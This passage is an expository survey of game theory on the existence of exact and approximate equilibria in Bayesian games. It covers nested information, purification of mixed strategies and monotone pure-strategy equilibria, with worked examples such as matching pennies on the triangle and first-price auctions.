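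An earlier preprint, *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic and Solan, 2024), obtained only approximate equilibria and left exact ones open. The approximation relies on nested beliefs about beliefs stopping after finitely many levels. If player 1 knows player 2's type, then what player 2 believes about player 1's knowledge of that type is just what player 2 knows. We can therefore round player 1's belief about the payoffs to a finite grid, and then round player 2's joint belief about the payoffs and player 1's rounded belief. The resulting game has finitely many types, so it has an equilibrium. The same strategies form a Bayesian $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game if the grids are fine enough.

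### How limits introduce correlation

The limit of approximate equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero need not be an equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 observe the same uniform number $t$, player 3 observes nothing, and each of the three chooses L or R. Players 1 and 2 each earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Player 3 earns 1 from L if the other two match and 0 if they don't. She earns 3/2 from R if player 1 chooses L and 0 otherwise.

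Let players 1 and 2 choose L when the $r$-th binary digit of $t$ is 0 and R otherwise, and let player 3 always choose L. She earns 1, while R would earn her 3/4, so this is an equilibrium for every $r$. As we saw earlier, the strategies of players 1 and 2 converge to independent coin tosses, which match only half the time. Player 3 would then earn 1/2 from L and 3/4 from R, so the limit strategies are not an equilibrium. The joint behavior of players 1 and 2 approaches a single shared coin toss between (L, L) and (R, R), which separate behavioral strategies cannot reproduce.

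As $r$ grows, player 3's expected payoffs converge to 1 from L and 3/4 from R, and at almost every $t$ the action pairs of players 1 and 2 have two accumulation points, (L, L) and (R, R). Purification removes the shared coin by selecting one of these points for each $t$ so that player 3's expected payoffs equal their limits. Selecting (L, L) for $t<1/2$ and (R, R) otherwise does this, and the resulting profile is an equilibrium. Selecting (L, L) everywhere would fail, because player 3 would then earn 3/2 from R.

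As in the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, we replace the lottery at each type with a deterministic choice while preserving a finite list of integrals. The types need not be atomless, because at a type with positive probability there is no lottery to remove once we pass to a subsequence of approximate equilibria that converges at that type.

### One purification for every type

One such selection is not enough when there are more levels of information. Suppose there are four players with two actions each. Player 4 observes nothing, player 3 observes $t_3$, and players 1 and 2 observe a common type that determines $t_3$. Jacobovic and colleagues start with player 4, the least informed, and choose limits for her strategy and for her expected payoff from each action.

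The next step is to choose, for every $t_3$, a limit for player 3's strategy and for the expected payoffs of players 3 and 4 from each of the four combinations of their actions. Averaged over all values of $t_3$, these choices must give the payoffs already recorded for player 4.

The last step is to choose limits for players 1 and 2 at each of their types. For every $t_3$, the average over the types compatible with it must reproduce the payoffs recorded at $t_3$, so there is a separate purification problem for each of a continuum of values of $t_3$. At every stage, the new limits must also come from subsequences along which the earlier choices are still limits.

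For a single $t_3$, a suitable selection exists by an argument like the one in the three-player game. But solutions chosen separately for each $t_3$ might not form a measurable strategy. This is the same danger as in Hellman's game, and a 1987 theorem of Jean-François Mertens averts it. Let $y$ be a parameter, such as $t_3$ together with the limits already chosen, and let $z$ be a better-informed player's type, with distribution $Q(\cdot\,|\,y)$ given $y$. For every $y$ and $z$, let $F(y,z)$ be a nonempty compact set of admissible vectors that depends measurably on $y$ and $z$ and stays within a fixed bound. The theorem provides a single measurable function $h$ with values $h(y,v,z)$ in $F(y,z)$ such that

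$$\int h(y,v,z)\,Q(dz\,|\,y)=v$$

for every $y$ and every average $v$ that some selection from $F(y,\cdot)$ attains. So one measurable function solves all the purification problems at once.

The proof repeats this step for each player, from the least informed to the best informed. In the resulting profile, each type's strategy is a limit of strategies that were nearly optimal for it, and the expected payoffs are the limits of the corresponding payoffs. The possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero in the limit, so the new profile is an exact equilibrium.

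This equilibrium is generally not pure. The purification step selects one limit strategy for each type, and that strategy may itself randomize over actions. The theorem could not guarantee a pure equilibrium. If two players observe the same uniform number and then play matching pennies, their information is nested, but each must play heads and tails with equal probability at almost every type, because an opponent who sees the same number could predict any choice based on it.

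### Trees and compact action sets

The theorem extends to tree-shaped hierarchies, where each player knows the types of everyone below her, provided that her payoff depends only on herself and the players above and below her. The theorem would be false without this restriction on payoffs. Some Bayesian games have no equilibrium, and we could make the information in any of them form a tree by adding a player who knows everybody's type and has only one action.

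For compact metric action sets, Jacobovic and colleagues prove a weaker result. If payoffs are continuous in actions and bounded by an integrable function of the types, then a game with nested information has a Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$. The proof first sets payoffs to zero on a set of types that contributes little to expected payoffs, so that the remaining payoffs are bounded. Outside another set of small probability, the payoffs are uniformly continuous in actions, so finite grids of actions are nearly as good as the full action sets. The theorem for finite actions then gives an exact equilibrium of the simplified game, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Players may make large mistakes at the neglected types, so the result is stated for Harsanyi equilibria. Jacobovic and colleagues say a later paper will give a stronger result for Bayesian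 $\varepsilon$-equilibria, but they don't establish exact equilibria for infinite action sets.

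## How close can a pure strategy come when no exact one exists?

Matching pennies on the triangle has a behavioral equilibrium but no pure one, because player 1 would have to play heads on exactly half of every interval $[0,x]$. She can come close by dividing $[0,1]$ into 100 equal intervals and playing heads on the first, third, fifth and so on. For every $x$, the part of $[0,x]$ where she plays heads then has length within 0.005 of $x/2$, and the error is largest at the end of each heads interval.

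### Alternating heads and tails

Suppose both players choose heads on this set and tails elsewhere, and the payoffs are $+1$ and $-1$. Their coins match half of the time, so each earns 0 on average, as with coin tosses. But both choose heads slightly more often than tails. As we saw earlier, player 2 can gain $1/N$ against $N$ alternating intervals, here 0.01, by always choosing tails. Player 1 can gain the same amount by always choosing heads.

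The players are therefore in a Harsanyi 0.01-equilibrium, but a few types make large mistakes. If player 2's type is below 0.01, he knows that player 1 has chosen heads, yet he also chooses heads and loses 1, when tails would have won him 1. These types have a total probability of only 0.0001.

Intervals of unequal length keep the gain from switching small for these types too. Let player 1 cut $[0,1]$ at $0.99,\,0.99^2,\,0.99^3,\dots$ and alternate between heads and tails from one piece to the next, and let player 2 use the mirror image of this pattern. Each type then faces heads and tails with probabilities that differ by at most 0.01. No type can gain more than 0.02 by switching, so these strategies form a Bayesian 0.02-equilibrium.

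Alternation also works in the two-player game with actions in $[-1,1]$. If both players play $t$ on every other one of the 100 equal intervals and $-t$ on the rest, no type can gain more than 0.005 by deviating.

Letting the number of intervals go to infinity does not produce an exact pure equilibrium. Like the earlier rules based on binary digits, the strategies converge in the weak-star topology to a fair coin toss at every type. If they also converged to a pure strategy at almost every type, that strategy would have to be the same weak-star limit, which is impossible because the coin toss is not pure. Expected payoffs are continuous in this topology, so the possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero, although no pure strategy attains that limit.

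### Approximate equivalence

Hosoya and Yu call two strategies of a player $\varepsilon$-equivalent if replacing one by the other changes every player's expected payoff by less than $\varepsilon$, whatever strategies the others use. An $\varepsilon$-purification is a pure strategy that is $\varepsilon$-equivalent to the original. Player 1's alternating strategy on the triangle is an $\varepsilon$-purification of her coin toss for every $\varepsilon>0.01$.

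Such substitutes nearly preserve equilibria. Suppose $g$ is an equilibrium with $n$ players and every $g_i^*$ is an $\varepsilon$-purification of $g_i$. Replacing the strategies one at a time gives, for any deviation $g_i'$,

$$U_i(g_i',g^*_{-i})\le U_i(g_i',g_{-i})+(n-1)\varepsilon\le U_i(g)+(n-1)\varepsilon\le U_i(g^*)+(2n-1)\varepsilon .$$

So $g^*$ is a Harsanyi $(2n-1)\varepsilon$-equilibrium. For two players the bound is $3\varepsilon$, which is conservative, since the alternating players on the triangle can gain only 0.01.

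### How much opponents may know

Aumann, Katznelson, Radner and colleagues (1983), in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, proved that with finitely many actions, every behavioral strategy has an $\varepsilon$-purification for every $\varepsilon>0$ under a weak condition on the prior. The condition is that types are conditionally atomless, meaning that each player's type still has an atomless distribution given all the other players' types.

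This condition allows strong correlation between types. The triangle satisfies it, because each player's type is uniformly distributed on an interval given the other's. It also holds when both players observe the same number $x$ and each also observes a private uniform number, even though these types have no joint density with respect to the product of their marginals. The condition fails if they observe only $x$. In matching pennies, player 2 could then predict player 1's action under any pure strategy and win 1 every time, so player 1's coin toss has no $\varepsilon$-purification for any $\varepsilon\le1$.

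An equilibrium can be purified approximately if each player's type is atomless given the type of any single opponent. This is weaker than requiring it to be atomless given all the opponents' types together. For example, suppose three players observe $t_1$, $t_2$ and the fractional part of $t_1+t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are independent and uniform. Any two of these numbers determine the third, but one alone reveals nothing about either of the others. The weaker condition suffices because checking an equilibrium involves only one deviating player at a time, while everyone else follows a known strategy, whereas an $\varepsilon$-purification has to work against every combination of the opponents' strategies.

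According to its abstract, *On the purification of mixed strategies* (Yu, Hosoya and Maruyama, 2018) reworks the 1983 examples in which purification is impossible and rigorously proves the approximate result suggested in the earlier paper.

### From finite to compact action sets

Hosoya and Yu extend both results to compact metric action sets. Payoffs must be continuous in actions and bounded by an integrable function of the types, but they may depend on everyone's types. The type spaces can be the unit interval, Euclidean spaces or any other spaces with the same measurable structure, so they need not be saturated.

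Combining this with Balder's existence theorem, they show that a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists for every $\varepsilon>0$ if the density condition holds and each player's type is atomless given any single opponent's type. Only the existence step uses the density condition. When that condition holds, it is enough to check that each player's own type distribution is atomless, because the distribution of $t_i$ given the others' types has a density with respect to its marginal and so has no atoms if the marginal has none. The theorem therefore applies both to matching pennies on the triangle and to the two-player game with actions in $[-1,1]$, neither of which has an exact pure equilibrium.

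The pure strategies in these results take only finitely many values. Because the action set is compact, some finite grid has a point close to every action. Payoffs are continuous, so moving each action to a nearby grid point hardly changes expected payoffs, whatever the opponents do. Rounding the probabilities as well leaves the player with finitely many distributions over the grid, each of which she uses on some event.

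The next step replaces this simplified strategy by a pure one. Take an event on which the player randomizes according to a fixed distribution $s$, and cut it into many small pieces. For each piece, draw one action from $s$, independently of the other draws, and let her play that action throughout the piece. Suppose an opponent of type $y$ assigns the pieces probabilities $p_1(y),\dots,p_M(y)$. The probability he assigns to a given action on this event now depends on the draws. Its average over the draws is the original probability, and its variance is at most

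$$\sum_{j=1}^M p_j(y)^2\le\max_j p_j(y).$$

Conditional atomlessness makes the largest $p_j(y)$ small for almost every $y$ once the pieces are short enough, so the squared error, averaged over the draws and the opponent's types, is also small. At least one outcome of the draws has an error no larger than this average, and the player adopts that outcome as her pure strategy. If payoffs depend on types, the same calculation works with payoff-weighted probabilities. Hosoya and Yu also approximate the opponents' strategies by strategies on a finite grid, so only finitely many such weights matter.

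Random draws are less efficient than alternation when alternation works. If player 1 on the triangle tosses a coin once for each of 100 intervals and keeps the results, player 2's best reply earns about 0.1 on average, ten times as much as against the alternating strategy. But alternation can fail completely when an opponent's information matches the pattern. Suppose the decimal digits of player 1's type are either all even or all odd, with the digits otherwise independent and equally likely, and player 2 learns which. Her type's distribution is still atomless given what he knows. If she alternates across 100 equal intervals, however, she plays heads at every type with even digits and tails at every type with odd digits, so player 2 can predict her choice. The same happens with 1,000 intervals or any other power of ten, whereas independent draws break the pattern.

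This argument doesn't use Lyapunov's theorem, because approximate purification only needs the errors to average out.

Hosoya and Yu regard the finite number of actions as an advantage, because real people can't always adjust their behavior finely to what they observe. This argument is only partly convincing, because even a player who uses just two actions has to tell apart types that differ by as little as the width of one piece, and the pieces narrow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

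The approximation also applies to payoffs, not exact action frequencies. Suppose the original strategy draws an action uniformly from $[0,1]$. The pure substitute uses only a finite set of actions, and the original has probability 0 of choosing any action in that set. The two distributions can still be close in the sense that they give similar averages for any fixed continuous function, which is the kind of closeness that continuous payoffs require. Whether the theorem holds without compact action sets is an open question.

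### Monotone strategies

A second approach is to look for an exact pure equilibrium directly, without trying to reproduce the original randomized one. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, considers types that are real numbers with a bounded joint density. Types may be correlated, and payoffs may depend on the types of others. A strategy is monotone if higher types never take lower actions. The single-crossing condition requires that when a player's opponents all use monotone strategies and one of her types prefers a higher action to a lower one, all her higher types prefer it too.

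For example, let two players on the triangle each earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise, and count heads as the higher action. A player with a high type expects the other's type to be high too, so if the opponent plays heads above some cutoff, heads becomes more attractive as the player's own type rises, and single crossing holds. "Always heads" and "always tails" are monotone equilibria in which both players earn 1. In the one other monotone equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads above 1/3, player 2 chooses heads above 2/3, and both earn 2/3. Tossing fair coins at every type is also an equilibrium, but each player earns only 1/2, so no monotone equilibrium reproduces it.

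With finitely many actions, Athey describes a monotone strategy by its jump points, the types at which the player moves up to the next action. Suppose there are two actions, so a strategy has a single cutoff, and that cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 are both best replies. Then almost every type between them is indifferent, so a cutoff of 0.4 is also a best reply. The set of best cutoffs is therefore convex, although the average of two different pure strategies is not pure. Single crossing gives the same convexity for vectors of jump points, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a monotone equilibrium.

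When actions form an interval and payoffs are continuous in them, Athey takes monotone equilibria on finer and finer grids of actions. By Helly's selection theorem, every bounded sequence of nondecreasing functions on an interval has a subsequence that converges at each point to a nondecreasing function, so the limit of the strategies is also a pure strategy. By continuity, no player can gain by deviating from this limit, so it is an exact equilibrium. Alternating strategies have no such limit because they switch more and more often, whereas a monotone strategy with two actions can switch only once.

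The earlier counterexamples violate single crossing. In matching pennies on the triangle, if player 1 chooses heads at high types, player 2 expects heads more often as his own type rises, and he wants to mismatch. Renaming his actions makes player 1 violate the condition instead. In the game with actions in $[-1,1]$, player 2's strategy of playing $t_2$ is monotone, but player 1's best reply to it is $-t_1$, which falls as her type rises.

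Economists can often verify the condition from the payoffs and the prior. It holds if types are affiliated and payoffs are supermodular, which roughly means that a player gains more from raising their action when their own type, or another player's action or type, is higher. It also holds if types are affiliated and payoffs are nonnegative with supermodular logarithms, as in many models of price competition.

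Auctions are harder to handle because payoffs jump at ties. Athey proves that in a class of auctions, the limit strategies never have two or more bidders placing positive probability on the same bid, so the limit is still an equilibrium despite the jumps. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, allow bidders to differ, with interdependent values and affiliated signals. Single crossing can fail in their model, but only when winning bids tie or a bid is so high that the bidder would do better to stay out. They avoid ties by giving the bidders finite bid sets with no serious bid in common, and then make the sets finer. They also need single crossing only at individually rational bids.

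### More general types and actions

*Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams 2003) extends Athey's approach to types and actions that have several components. An action might be a list of bids for several units, for example. The theorem requires single crossing and quasi-supermodularity in a player's own action. Quasi-supermodularity means, roughly, that if raising one component of the action is worthwhile, it remains worthwhile when the other components are higher.

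Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, shows that the set of monotone best replies only needs to be contractible, rather than convex. A set of strategies is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a single strategy without leaving the set. Suppose types lie in $[0,1]$, and let $s$ be a monotone best reply and $\bar s$ the largest one. If the player follows $s$ below a cutoff and $\bar s$ above it, each type still plays one of its best actions, and the combined strategy is monotone because $\bar s$ is never below $s$. As the cutoff moves from 1 to 0, the strategy changes from $s$ to $\bar s$, and it does so continuously if the type distribution is atomless. The set is then contractible, so a fixed-point theorem of Eilenberg and Montgomery applies.

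This method requires only that monotone best replies to monotone strategies exist and that the larger of two such replies, type by type, is also a best reply. Single crossing is one way to ensure that they exist. The theorem doesn't require a joint density either, because monotonicity provides the compactness that the density condition provides for behavioral strategies. Two players may, for example, observe the same uniform number. Reny also lets the modeler choose the order that defines monotonicity. In a multi-unit auction with risk-averse bidders, a monotone equilibrium may not exist if one type counts as higher only when all its components are higher, but Reny proves that one exists under a different order.

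A monotone equilibrium can still rest on implausible behavior. *Monotone Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2025) describes a first-price auction with whole-number bids from 0 to 8, in which bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 5 and bidder 2's between 7 and 8. In one monotone equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 bids at least her value and loses nothing only because she never wins. If bidder 2 had even a small chance of making each possible bid by mistake, bidder 1 would do better to bid 0.

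They therefore look for monotone equilibria that survive small mistakes, and give a two-action game with independent types that satisfies single crossing but has no such equilibrium. Single crossing requires only that the gain from a higher action, once positive, stay positive as the player's type increases. An equilibrium of this kind does exist if the gain itself increases with type and, when actions have several components, payoffs are also supermodular in the player's own action.
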